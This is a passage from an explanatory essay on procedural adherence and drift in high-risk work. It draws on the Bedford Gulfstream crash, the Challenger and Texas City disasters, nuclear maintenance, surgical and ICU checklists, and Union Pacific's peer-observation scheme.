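How much freedom workers should have probably depends on how much time they have. The Swissair crew had about 20 minutes from the first smell of smoke to the crash, and nobody on the ground could have rewritten their checklists in that time. The Clairton crew was preparing for a job eight days away, so they could have stopped and asked an engineer what would happen if the gates closed with the pump running.

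### Rules that help and rules that control

In their 1996 paper *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, management researchers Paul Adler and Bryan Borys asked why employees welcome some rules and resent others. (Bryan Borys is not the David Borys who wrote with Hale.) They argued that "coercive" rules are meant to force reluctant people to do what managers want, whereas "enabling" rules help people do their work well. A factory's rules can be enabling even when there are many of them.

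Adler and Borys identify four features of enabling rules. Users can repair them when they fail, understand the reasons behind them, see how their task fits into the wider process, and adapt them where necessary. At Clairton, an enabling procedure might have stated the valve's pressure limit and explained that closed gates would trap the water. A worker who knew this would have had good reason to stop when the gates jammed, even if the procedure did not mention jamming.

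Their example of enabling bureaucracy is NUMMI, a car factory in Fremont, California, that Toyota and General Motors opened as a joint venture in 1984. Most of its first workers had worked at the same site under General Motors, when absenteeism was at least 20 per cent. At NUMMI, team members timed one another with stopwatches, looked for the best way to do each task, compared their results with the other shift's, and wrote the standard themselves. Everyone then had to follow it until the team agreed on a better one. A worker who could not keep up or spotted a problem could pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line.

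This arrangement draws on both views of rules. Workers had little freedom to depart from the standard, but they could change it much more easily than the refinery workers who waited months for a correction. Absenteeism fell to 3 or 4 per cent. Standard work does not explain all of that drop, because NUMMI also had new managers and a commitment to avoid layoffs. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, two American writers on labour, called the system "management by stress", because workers who found a faster way to do a job could end up with more to do. A team may stop suggesting improvements if they lead to more work.

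### Does procedure quality predict adherence?

If Adler and Borys are right, workers should be more likely to follow procedures that help them. Hendricks and Peres (2021), in *Beyond human error*, tested something close to this by surveying workers in high-risk industries. *A Survey of Process Safety Workers' Attitudes, Behaviors, and Outcomes* (2019), a conference abstract, appears to describe the same sample, 174 people mostly in oil, gas and chemicals who answered anonymously over about four weeks. Respondents rated the quality and usefulness of their procedures, their own attitude to compliance and their employer's safety climate. They also reported how often they deviated from procedures and how many incidents and near misses they had been in.

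According to Mitchell's *Worker safety goes beyond human error*, an article from Peres's university, workers who rated their procedures more highly reported fewer deviations, incidents and near misses. Less experienced workers, and those with a more positive attitude to compliance, also deviated less, but overall procedure quality was a better predictor than any characteristic of the workers. A procedure can be accurate and clearly written and still be of little help with the job, and how useful workers considered procedures was the best predictor of whether they used them, even after allowing for quality.

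These findings suggest that a company with poor adherence should examine its procedures before blaming its workforce, but they do not prove that better procedures would reduce deviations. The same people rated the procedures and reported their own behaviour in the survey, so someone who often deviates may call the procedures poor to justify it, and someone who has had a near miss may blame the procedure afterwards. Nobody independently checked the quality of the documents. Mitchell reports that confirming the results will take experiments and studies that follow workers over time.

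*A systems model of procedures in high-risk work environments* (2024), a later analysis, also used a survey of 174 workers, apparently the same ones. The link between procedure quality and deviations varied with how long workers had been in their position. Safety climate had little or no effect by itself but mattered more in combination with task frequency and time in the industry. Such combinations are hard to establish with so few people, because splitting 174 workers into high and low groups on three characteristics leaves an average of about 22 in each group. A few unusual answers could change the result.

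## How skipped steps become habit and how they are detected

Before take-off, the pilots of a business jet move the control column, wheel and pedals as far as they will go in each direction to check that nothing is blocking the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The surfaces are almost always free to move, because the pilots have already released the lock that holds the surfaces still on the ground. Pilots who skip this control check will therefore usually take off just as safely and slightly sooner.

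Drift is the gradual spread of deviations until they become the normal way of working. A person who skips a step saves time at once, and after enough uneventful repetitions, skipping it no longer feels like a decision. Colleagues copy the shorter version. *Procedural Drift* (Baron, 2018) describes the "black book" of rewritten procedures that some aircraft technicians keep and often deny having. Baron, a safety consultant, accepts that some rewrites correct a faulty manual, but thinks most exist to save time. New technicians then learn the job from people who work this way, and may never have seen anyone follow the official procedure.

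### Normalisation of deviance and practical drift

The best-known account of this process is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and all seven crew members died. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

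Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that she chose the case because a presidential commission had found that NASA managers broke their own rules. Thirteen months into the project, she checked three of the most controversial "violations" against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had complied. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after engineers had done an extra review.

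Damage to the O-rings had become normal. Engineers at first treated it as a sign of danger, then analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. The next successful flight seemed to prove them right, and the decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance and described the result as "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

Her explanation has three parts. Repeated decisions created a shared belief that the damage was acceptable, which she calls the "production of culture". Engineers and managers also worked in a "culture of production", where everyone saw compromises between safety, cost and schedule as ordinary. Finally, "structural secrecy" hid how serious the problem was. Launch reviews began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but were down to two pages and ten minutes by the most senior level.

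The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because each safe flight encouraged another. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers had analysed the damage and believed it was safe to fly. But she also says that successful flights helped convince them. So Feynman was right about the weakness in their reasoning, even if nobody at NASA thought they were gambling.

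People now use Vaughan's phrase for almost any bad habit at work. Baron applies it to technicians who skip an inspection because "it never leaks". The problem at NASA was different, because an auditor who compared the decisions with the rules would have found little wrong.

"Practical drift" describes the technicians better. Snook defines it in *Friendly Fire* as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He studied how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigations found no single culprit, and Snook concluded that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict. Drift is especially dangerous when several groups work together, because each may assume that the others still follow the written procedure.

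### The crash at Bedford

NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) describes the crash of a Gulfstream G-IV business jet at Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, on the evening of 31 May 2014. Unlike the Model 299's crew, the G-IV's crew had a checklist item for releasing the control lock and another, the control check, that would have shown the lock was still on.

The two pilots worked for the jet's owners and nearly always flew together. The captain that night had flown this jet for about seven years. The first officer was also the company's chief pilot, so he was responsible for making sure they both followed its procedures.

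At about 9.30 pm the pilots started the engines to take four passengers home to Atlantic City from a charity event. They should already have released the lock by pushing down a red handle near the throttles. In the 11 minutes between boarding and reaching the runway, neither pilot mentioned any of the five checklists due before take-off, and they did not do the control check.

As the jet turned onto the runway, the pilots saw a message that the rudder had reached a limit, because the lock was holding it. They discussed it briefly and carried on, as the manual allowed. The captain pushed the throttles forward, but they stopped at about half their usual travel. Instead of abandoning the take-off, he switched on the automatic throttle, which moved them a little further. By 80 knots the control column should have moved back by itself as air pressed on the elevator, but it stayed where it was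 and neither pilot commented.

At 125 knots, the first officer called for the captain to raise the nose. A second later, the captain said the lock was on. He said so seven times in about 13 seconds, and the first officer never replied. Investigators calculated that the jet could have stopped on the paved surface if the crew had braked and cut the power within 11 seconds of the captain's first remark.

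Instead, one pilot shut off hydraulic pressure to the controls, probably to free the lock. Another pilot told investigators that some G-IV crews did this on the ground when they had forgotten the lock, to avoid shutting down the engines. At 150 knots, however, the air pressed so hard on the elevator that releasing the lock would have taken about 189 pounds of force on the handle. The shortcut had made forgetting the lock a minor inconvenience, but trying it at that speed used up the time the crew needed to stop.

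The pilots began braking 10 seconds after the captain's first remark and reduced power four seconds later. The jet left the runway at 151 knots, broke through the airport fence and came to rest across a ravine, where it burned. The impact was survivable, but the fire spread too fast for anyone to escape. Both pilots, the flight attendant and all four passengers died.

### The evidence on the memory card

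A removable memory card in the jet's recorder held data from 176 take-offs by the same two pilots since 31 August 2013. Before the 175 flights that preceded the crash, they had done a complete control check twice, a partial one 16 times and none 157 times. The NTSB concluded that they had missed complete checks before 98 per cent of those flights and that the omission was intentional and habitual.

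A pilot who had flown with the captain two or three times, several years earlier, remembered him doing a complete control check before every flight, but from memory rather than item by item from the checklist. If that is right, the captain first stopped using the checklist and later stopped doing the check. This fits the pattern expected from drift, but it rests on one colleague's memory of a few flights.

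The NTSB suggests that two pilots who always fly together are especially prone to drift. At a large airline, pilots keep meeting new colleagues who expect the standard procedure. But Dismukes and Berman observed that airline crews on their first day together deviated more often than other crews, which seems to point the other way. Both could be true, because pilots who know each other well may make fewer mistakes but have no new colleague to notice when they stop doing something.

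The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and warned that they could lose their jobs for wilfully ignoring procedures. Outside auditors approved its safety management system in 2010 and 2012, but they did not observe a flight during the second audit because none was scheduled. They relied on the captains' annual simulator checks as evidence that the pilots used checklists properly. Both pilots completed simulator courses in September 2013, during the period when the card shows them skipping control checks at work. The courses could show that they knew how to follow procedures, but not whether they usually did.

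The card held the evidence for months before the crash, but nobody looked at it because the company had no programme for reviewing flight data. Anyone who had examined even the first month's flights would probably have seen the pattern.

### The interlock that did not work

The G-IV also had a mechanical interlock that was supposed to stop the throttles at about 6 degrees while the lock was on, which would have given too little power for the jet to gain much speed. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved 18 to 24 degrees. At Bedford the interlock reduced the engines' power but still let the jet reach take-off speed.

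Gulfstream had changed the shape of the mechanism from earlier models. The company showed that the new version met the rules by reviewing three engineering drawings, and nobody tested whether it worked before the FAA approved the G-IV in 1987. Crews who always released the lock would not have discovered the fault, so it could remain hidden through decades of normal flying.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the missed control check, the attempt to take off with the lock on and the late decision to stop. It said the contributing factors were the crew's habit of ignoring checklists, Gulfstream's faulty interlock and the FAA's failure to notice the fault. It recommended fitting a working interlock to every existing G-IV.

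### How common were missing checks?

The NTSB could not tell whether the Bedford crew were unusual, because it found no data on how often business jet crews did the control check. It asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), which represents companies that operate their own aircraft, to find out. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Analysts used recorded data to see whether each control surface the manufacturer required crews to check had moved fully in both directions.

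Crews did not complete the check on 17.66 per cent of flights. They did part of it on 15.62 per cent and none of it on 2.03 per cent. The Bedford crew did none of it on about 90 per cent of their flights, an extreme rate by comparison. But the figures probably understate how often business aviation crews fail to complete the check, because the data came from operators that monitored their flights. According to the NBAA, only 1 per cent of business aircraft operators did so. Those operators were probably more careful than most, and their pilots may have known that somebody could look at the data.

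The partial checks are harder to interpret because some pilots may have thought they had done the check properly. A check counted as partial if even one surface fell short of its full movement, and manufacturers describe the check in different ways. The headline summary of *Bad Habits* (Werfelman, 2016) refers to nearly one-fifth of pilots habitually neglecting the check, but the NBAA counted flights, not pilots. The same average could come from a minority of crews who never finish the check or from every crew leaving it unfinished about one time in six. An operator could deal with a few persistent offenders individually, but if everyone sometimes falls short, it would do better to review the procedure and training.

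Two weeks after the crash, the NTSB disclosed in its preliminary report that the crew had not done a control check. The share of flights with no check averaged 2.80 per cent before the accident and 1.47 per cent afterwards. January 2013 was unusually bad, at 6.29 per cent, but without it the earlier average would still have been about 2.6 per cent, assuming a similar number of flights each month. The improvement was therefore probably real, but it did not last. The rate fell as low as 0.91 per cent in October 2014 and was back at 2.03 per cent by the end of 2015.

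The overall rate of incomplete checks barely changed, from 17.66 per cent up to the final accident report in September 2015 to 17.58 per cent in the three months after it. Some crews seem to have stopped skipping the whole check for a while because of the news of seven deaths, but the news did little to reduce partial checks.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled and overheated a tall tower used to separate liquid hydrocarbons. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces how the liquid overflowed, passed through the safety valves and escaped from a stack that was open to the air. The liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

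BP's investigators first concluded that the unit's managers and operators had overfilled and overheated the tower, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005). The conclusion was correct, but it did not explain why experienced staff would run a start-up that way.

Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* reports that Chemical Safety Board investigators found raised pressure in the tower during eight of the 16 earlier start-ups since 2000. High pressure does not prove that operators ignored the procedure each time, but the board found that the working environment encouraged them to depart from it. The written procedure lacked sufficient instructions and did not match what operators did, and staff had changed steps without the required formal hazard review. Operators were also tired and short-staffed, and some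 of their instruments did not work.

An abnormal start-up that ended safely made the next one look less alarming, as had happened with the damaged O-rings. A better escape route for the liquid could also have prevented the explosion. In 2002 BP considered connecting the tower to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely, but decided against it.

In a 2007 news release, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the BP Texas City explosion on "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". According to ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), the board found that managers focused mostly on the injury rate while the wider safety programme had serious deficiencies. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts, so they can improve greatly while operators keep overfilling a tower.

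The refinery's record was poor even by the cruder measure of deaths. Accidents there had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years, an average of about one every 16 months. At that rate, many years would pass without a death even if nothing had improved, so a year without one was weak evidence that the refinery was safe. Some people at BP evidently knew this, because one of the key risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone".

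### How airlines look for drift

Many airlines now routinely review data from ordinary flights, a practice called flight data monitoring. Software searches the recordings for events such as a fast approach, a late flap setting or a missing control check, and analysts look for patterns across the fleet. Airlines commonly withhold crews' names from managers, but a trusted intermediary, often a pilot chosen by the union, can ask a crew what happened.

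This method covers every recorded flight, including those when nobody expects to be watched. At Bedford it would have revealed the missing control checks, but not whether the pilots read their checklists aloud. That would have required the voice recorder or an observer in the cockpit, as in a line operations safety audit. The method also cannot show whether a pilot who moves the controls fully is paying attention or looking at a phone.

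Reports from staff can explain why people depart from a procedure. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and others can write confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally won't punish someone for an unintentional breach that they report within ten days, though it makes exceptions for crimes and accidents. Baron describes a study of 458 reports to the system from aircraft technicians. Missing information, which a flight recorder could not have revealed, was the most common fault in maintenance documents, mentioned in 48 per cent of the reports.

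The reports are anonymous by the time anyone else reads them, so an airline may not learn that its own crews have a problem. Many US airlines therefore also run protected voluntary reporting programmes. A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reads each report and decides what to do, such as giving a pilot extra training or rewriting a checklist. If the committee accepts the report, the person who sent it normally avoids punishment. The protection does not cover deliberate disregard for safety.

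These programmes depend on a just culture, a policy under which the organisation punishes reckless acts but not the honest errors that people report. Staff have little reason to report their own mistakes if a manager may use the report against them. They have the same fear about recorded data, and the *Safety Management Manual* from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, devotes a chapter to protecting safety information.

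Drift is hard to handle in a just culture because it is deliberate, at least at first, but rarely feels reckless to the people involved. One common test is whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same. If so, punishing one person will probably leave the practice unchanged. The Bedford company made a similar distinction in its manual, promising to investigate reports without punishing anyone but warning that wilful disregard of procedures could lead to dismissal. To report the missing checks, a pilot would have had to report himself and his only regular colleague, one of whom was the chief pilot. After years of uneventful flights, they may no longer have thought there was anything to report.

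### What plants look at, and who sees it

Factories and process plants rely more on audits, supervision, injury counts and reports of near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Each method can detect some kinds of drift and miss others.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Who usually sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data monitoring | Control movements, speeds and flight paths on every recorded flight | Conversation, attention and reasons | Airline analysts, often with a union representative |
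| Confidential reports | Reasons, confusing documents and close calls | Habits that people no longer notice, and how common they are | An outside body such as NASA |
| Protected voluntary reports | Problems at a particular airline | Deliberate deviations that people are afraid to admit | The airline, the regulator and usually the union |
| Audits | Missing records and out-of-date procedures | What happens when the auditors are away | Managers, regulators or customers |
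| Supervision | How people do the work that day | Shortcuts that the supervisor also takes | The supervisor |
| Injury counts | Frequent accidents that hurt one person at a time | Shortcuts that have not yet hurt anyone | Managers, up to the most senior |
| Near-miss reports | Close calls that someone recognised | Abnormal events that everyone has come to expect | Supervisors and safety staff |

Supervisors are well placed to notice shortcuts, but they often face the same deadlines as the workers who take those shortcuts. An operator may have to report a bad start-up to someone who wanted the unit running by morning. The Chemical Safety Board found that the Texas City refinery lacked a culture of reporting and learning. A worker there who had seen high pressure in the tower several times might not have considered it a near miss.

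Plants can also monitor their operations much as airlines monitor flight data, because their control systems commonly store temperatures, pressures and liquid levels. A weekly search for start-ups with unusual pressure could have picked out half of the start-ups at Texas City since 2000. It would not have helped with a job such as opening a door plug, which leaves no trace in a control system unless somebody records it.

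Finding a problem does not guarantee that anyone will fix it, as Boeing's audits of unauthorised removals showed. At Texas City, a 2002 study warned of a major accident, and a 2003 audit found the plant's equipment in poor condition. The people who read such findings need enough authority to stop a start-up or pay for repairs, and somebody has to check later that they acted.

Flight data can reveal skipped steps only if someone looks for them. By the time of the Bedford crash, which killed seven people, some business jet operators had been recording their flights for years, and the NTSB considered it relatively simple to search the data for missing control checks. It found no sign that anyone had done so across the industry before the crash.

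## Whether culture or working conditions explain adherence

A mechanic may repair an airliner overnight, working alone on an unfamiliar fault with a departure time to meet. The pilot who flies it the next morning will be on board if the repair fails, and sits beside a colleague who can see nearly every switch. Any of these differences might affect how closely each follows procedures. There are at least seven plausible reasons why airline pilots might follow them so closely, and each predicts something different for other workplaces.

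| Possible reason | Hangars | Business jets | Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional culture and training | High adherence, since mechanics share the industry's values | High | Lower outside aerospace |
| The pilot's own life is at stake | Lower, since mechanics rarely fly in the aircraft | High | High for steps that protect the worker, lower for steps that protect the customer |
| Personal licences and regular tests | Middling, since many mechanics have licences but not a pilot's simulator tests | High | Low |
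| Short, standard, repeated tasks | Low on long or unusual repairs | High | High on an assembly line, low on rare jobs |
| A second qualified person present | Lower, since an inspector often comes later | High with two pilots | Low where people work alone |
| A regulator who can ground the operation | High | High | High in aircraft plants, lower in most others |
| Less pressure from line speed | Low just before a departure | Depends on the passengers | Low on a moving line |

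### Pilots with most of the advantages

Business jets are a useful test because nearly all of these explanations predict that their crews will follow procedures. The two pilots who crashed at Bedford had licences, recent simulator training and their own lives at stake, but they almost never did the complete control check. Business aviation crews in general also left the check incomplete quite often. Licences, training and personal risk are therefore not enough, even together, to ensure that crews complete it.

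Airline pilots provide an even better test, because the same people follow some rules and ignore others. Their training, licences, regulator and concern for their own safety do not change during a flight, so these factors cannot explain why they complete nearly all their checklist items but seldom go around from an unstable approach. Going around is much more burdensome than completing a checklist item, and the burden of complying seems to matter at least as much as who has to comply.

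The cultural explanation does not fit aircraft maintenance well. The technicians McDonald and colleagues surveyed at four firms had a strong professional culture, yet many did not follow the manual. A culture can evidently make people care about safety without convincing them that safety depends on following the written steps.

### Nuclear plants that corrected procedures quickly

A nuclear power plant periodically shuts down its reactor to refuel it, and maintenance staff have to fit hundreds of repairs, tests and modifications into the shutdown. The plant loses revenue until they finish. If haste alone made workers stop following procedures, we would expect it to happen during these shutdowns.

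*Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) describes two plants, called A1 and A2, that required "verbatim compliance", or following the procedure word for word. Workers at both plants managed it, although everyone knew that the procedures had mistakes and gaps.

At A1, neither workers nor foremen could change a maintenance procedure. The plant had as many "section engineers" as foremen, and during shutdowns it put the engineers in the foremen's offices. When a worker found a step that did not work, the foreman took it to an engineer, who could change it on the spot once both had signed. At A2, the foreman wrote the change with the crew. If it affected equipment important to safety, a committee of senior managers had to approve it first. The committee normally met every morning but could meet at any time if a job was waiting. Its members paid less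 attention to the technical details than to how the foreman and crew had decided a change was necessary.

A mechanic at A2 told Bourrier that anyone who failed to follow a procedure was in "big trouble", so workers usually had to get the procedure changed. They did face punishment, but the plant also gave them a quick, legitimate alternative to breaking the rule. The refinery and chemical workers who waited months or years for a correction lacked that option.

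Bourrier had earlier studied a French plant where managers left gaps in the procedures and workers filled them informally, which let the workers show their skill and keep some independence. When they expected a slow approval to upset their schedule, they worked around the approval process. A2's managers tried to approve changes quickly to prevent this. The French plant had an impressive safety record, though, so its informal methods were not obviously dangerous.

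This is good evidence that very different organisations can achieve adherence, and fast correction is the most obvious feature the two American plants shared. But Bourrier relied on observation and interviews and did not count deviations. The French plant also differed in its regulator, its labour relations and its managers' attitude to skilled work, and three plants are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

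Correcting documents quickly matters only if they are often wrong, and in nuclear maintenance they sometimes are. In 2020 ASN, the French nuclear regulator, attributed some poor maintenance to staff who had misapplied national documents and some to incorrect working documents. Stricter adherence would not have helped where the document was wrong.

Pressure from a regulator can also produce compliance without much improvement. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US regulator introduced new safety reviews at nuclear plants. In *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, Marcus (1988) found that plants with relatively poor safety records tended to respond in a rule-bound way and continued to perform poorly, while plants with strong records tended to keep their autonomy and continued to do well. Autonomy was not necessarily what made the stronger plants safer, since they may have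 had better staff whom the regulator could trust with more freedom.

### Industries that can refuse unusual work

René Amalberti, a French doctor and safety researcher, classifies industries by how much they rely on rules or on expert adaptation. Activities such as deep-sea fishing and mountaineering are at one extreme, where people accept great danger to do the job and depend on personal skill to survive. Fire services, merchant ships and much of surgery are in the middle, with procedures that they rely on experienced teams to adapt. Airlines, railways and nuclear power are at the other extreme, which Amalberti calls "ultra-safe", and depend mainly on standard procedures and close supervision.

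Ultra-safe industries can follow their rules partly because they avoid situations that the rules do not fit. An airline, for example, can cancel a flight when there is volcanic ash in the air. Trauma surgeons have to treat patients even when their injuries are unusual, and a hospital that copies a cockpit checklist does not change that.

This is a helpful way to think about copying rules between industries, but comparing whole industries cannot explain why pilots and mechanics, who both work in aviation, differ. Mechanics cannot turn away an aircraft because its fault is unusual, so in that respect their work is more like an emergency department's than a flight crew's.

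### The surgical checklist

The best-studied attempt to copy aviation's checklist is in hospitals. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item list for surgical teams to go through before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items prompt a specific action, such as giving antibiotics in time. The list is also supposed to improve how the team works together.

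A 2009 trial in eight hospitals in eight countries compared patients before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The trial had no control hospitals, so other changes could have contributed. Even so, the United Kingdom started a national programme within weeks.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in a three-month period afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.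 Neither change was statistically significant.

The checklists may still have saved lives. The fall in the death rate amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, a worthwhile gain if the checklists caused it. Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, but they rule out a reduction close to the 47 per cent or so that the 2009 trial's figures imply.

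Researchers disagree about why the results were so different. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61 per cent of the operations were day cases and about a fifth were on eyes. That helps explain why the death rate was low, but not why it fell so little. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, which was not significant either.

Surgical teams may not have used the checklist properly, although almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported 99 or 100 per cent compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote in response to the study. Each hospital typically had a coordinator, often a theatre nurse, who decided whether the team had completed the list, but a completed list does not prove that anybody stopped to listen.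 The compliance figures also date from the first half of 2013, and the last operations in the study took place in early 2011, so the figures cannot show how well teams used the list during the study.

Poor training is another possibility. Urbach and colleagues note that other studies matched the 2009 results only when they included team training or a wider safety system. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had used a special educational programme or a similar one. If training was the problem, the programmes were too weak, and the study did not measure their quality.

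Later reviews have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found that the list did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, from 2024, covers 13 before-and-after, longitudinal or cohort studies, whose results could reflect other changes in care. Another 2024 paper, *Safety of surgery*, found that the published meta-analyses consistently report that the list reduces deaths and complications, but rated overall confidence in their results "critically low". The list probably helps in some hospitals, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

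Ontario's most useful lesson about adherence concerns measurement. Ontario copied the list and added a duty to report its use publicly, which produced nearly perfect compliance on paper, but it had no independent check of what teams actually did. In a cockpit, by contrast, two pilots look at the same switch, and a flight recorder may later show where it was. *Aviation and healthcare* (2015), a review of what hospitals can learn from airlines, reasonably concludes that any transfer needs to be "nuanced".

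### Intensive care in Michigan and England

Intensive care units often give drugs through a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. Michigan's Keystone programme asked staff to follow five practices: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, prefer the vein under the collarbone, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes the original results, in which the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of line use within 18 months.

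Many people credited the programme's success to a simple checklist, an idea that *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* calls a myth. The programme also made many other changes. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each of the 103 participating units had a team that included a senior manager, an infection-control specialist, a doctor and a nurse. Teams met twice a year and spoke regularly by telephone. Hospitals also provided carts with everything needed to insert a line, and staff had permission to stop a colleague who skipped a step. The carts made the procedure easier to follow, and the permission gave staff a role something like a monitoring pilot's.

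Some evidence from Spain suggests that these additions mattered. *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control* reports that Spanish units which started with the checklist alone did not reduce infections, and that the rate fell only with the full programme. However, *Efficacy of introducing a checklist* describes a German hospital where infections fell by about 40 per cent although staff did not always complete the list. Staff there also received constant education about the checklist, so this intervention also involved more than the checklist itself.

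The Matching Michigan programme tried to repeat Michigan's success in more than 200 units in England between 2009 and 2011. The final rate in adult units was 1.48 infections per 1,000 days, almost the same as Michigan's. But units joined in stages, and those still waiting improved just as fast as those already taking part. The programme therefore had no clear effect beyond an improvement that was happening anyway.

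For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practices, five strengthened work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The government had promoted the same practices since 2007, so the programme offered most units little that was new. Its telephone conferences ended after poor attendance, and staff from different units did not meet again after two training events. Michigan had asked infection-control staff from outside the units to report the infections, while English units chose their own method.

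Many English staff saw the earlier government targets as harsh, and some regarded the programme as another order from above. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think this perception undermined the programme. Yet infections were already falling before many units joined, so the targets that staff resented may have worked. Michigan's original study had no comparison group either, but a later randomised trial elsewhere found that its methods did better than the general trend. Both persuasion and pressure can apparently improve practice, which counts against the view that adherence has to come from within the profession.

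### Union Pacific's peer observers

American train crews share several of the conditions that might explain adherence among pilots. The engineer, who drives the train, needs a personal certificate, works alongside a conductor and sits at the front of the train. Even so, a Union Pacific train passed a red signal near Macdona, Texas, on 28 June 2004 and hit another train. A tank car split open and released chlorine, which killed the conductor and two people in a nearby house.

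In 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, sponsored a new scheme in the company's San Antonio division, where the accident had happened. *Transformation of Safety Culture on the San Antonio Service Unit* (Zuschlag, Ranney and colleagues, 2012) describes how it worked. A steering committee drew up a checklist of safe and risky behaviour. Trained workers used it to observe colleagues, discussed the observations with them, and recorded the results without names. The committee then looked for causes that managers could fix, such as poor tools or procedures. The scheme began with the rules for staying alert when signals restrict a train's movement, and later expanded to the yards where workers assemble trains.

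Risky behaviour in San Antonio fell by about 80 per cent, according to the workers' observations. The rate at which engineers lost their certificates for serious rule breaches fell by 79 per cent there, but did not fall in the company's comparison divisions. This is the strongest result because it did not depend on workers' observations. Union Pacific had raised the penalties for some breaches in all its divisions in November 2006, so harsher punishment alone does not explain why only San Antonio improved.

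Derailments and other incidents fell by 81 per cent at Eagle Pass, the yard with the strongest version of the scheme, and by 32 per cent where the scheme was moderately strong. They did not change significantly where it was weak. Eagle Pass had only 27 workers to train, and new local leaders had arrived there at about the same time as the scheme. The Volpe Center's *Pilot Program Yields Significant Rail Safety Improvements, Evaluation Shows* (2016), a summary from the government research centre that carried out the evaluation, reports the 81 per cent fall without mentioning that it came from one yard.

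Two other measures did not confirm the gains. Injuries showed no detectable change, and compliance in managers' own tests got worse between the first and second phases. Zuschlag and colleagues distrust these tests because managers chose where to do them and may have become better at finding problems. Their objection is fair, but the steering committee also directed its observers to particular places. The evaluators advised on improving the scheme while assessing it, and one of them managed the project at the FRA. Recent fatal accidents and new leaders had also made San Antonio unusually ready to change.

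The scheme took about 0.8 per cent of working time and probably improved adherence. It also changed both culture and conditions, because workers began to trust managers more as managers dealt with the problems that observers reported. We cannot tell from the evaluation which mattered more. Workers were observed fairly rarely, since the average train crew member had a feedback session only once every seven months.

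Union Pacific planned to introduce similar schemes throughout the company, but its wider safety problems continued. The Federal Railroad Administration's *FRA Audit Report* (2021) refers to a "concerningly high number" of incidents and accidents there. The regulator later stopped an assessment of the company's safety culture because it found that employees had been coached on their answers, according to Trains' *FRA halts safety culture assessment of Union Pacific, citing coaching of workers*. The company blamed one employee's mistake, while the regulator said reports of coaching came from across the railway. These events don't test the San Antonio scheme itself, but the coaching is a good reason to be wary of measuring culture by asking people about it.

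### What would separate the explanations

The best-supported explanations concern the work itself. People are more likely to follow a procedure when it takes little time or effort and when they can quickly get a bad step in it corrected. A second person also seems to help, but only if they are willing to object. At Bedford the second pilot had the same habit as the first, whereas Michigan explicitly gave staff permission to interrupt.

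Short, repeated tasks have mixed effects on adherence. Repetition teaches people the steps, but many of the chemical workers deviated more on tasks they knew well. The door plug at Renton shows the danger of unfamiliar work, because hardly anyone on the team had opened one before.

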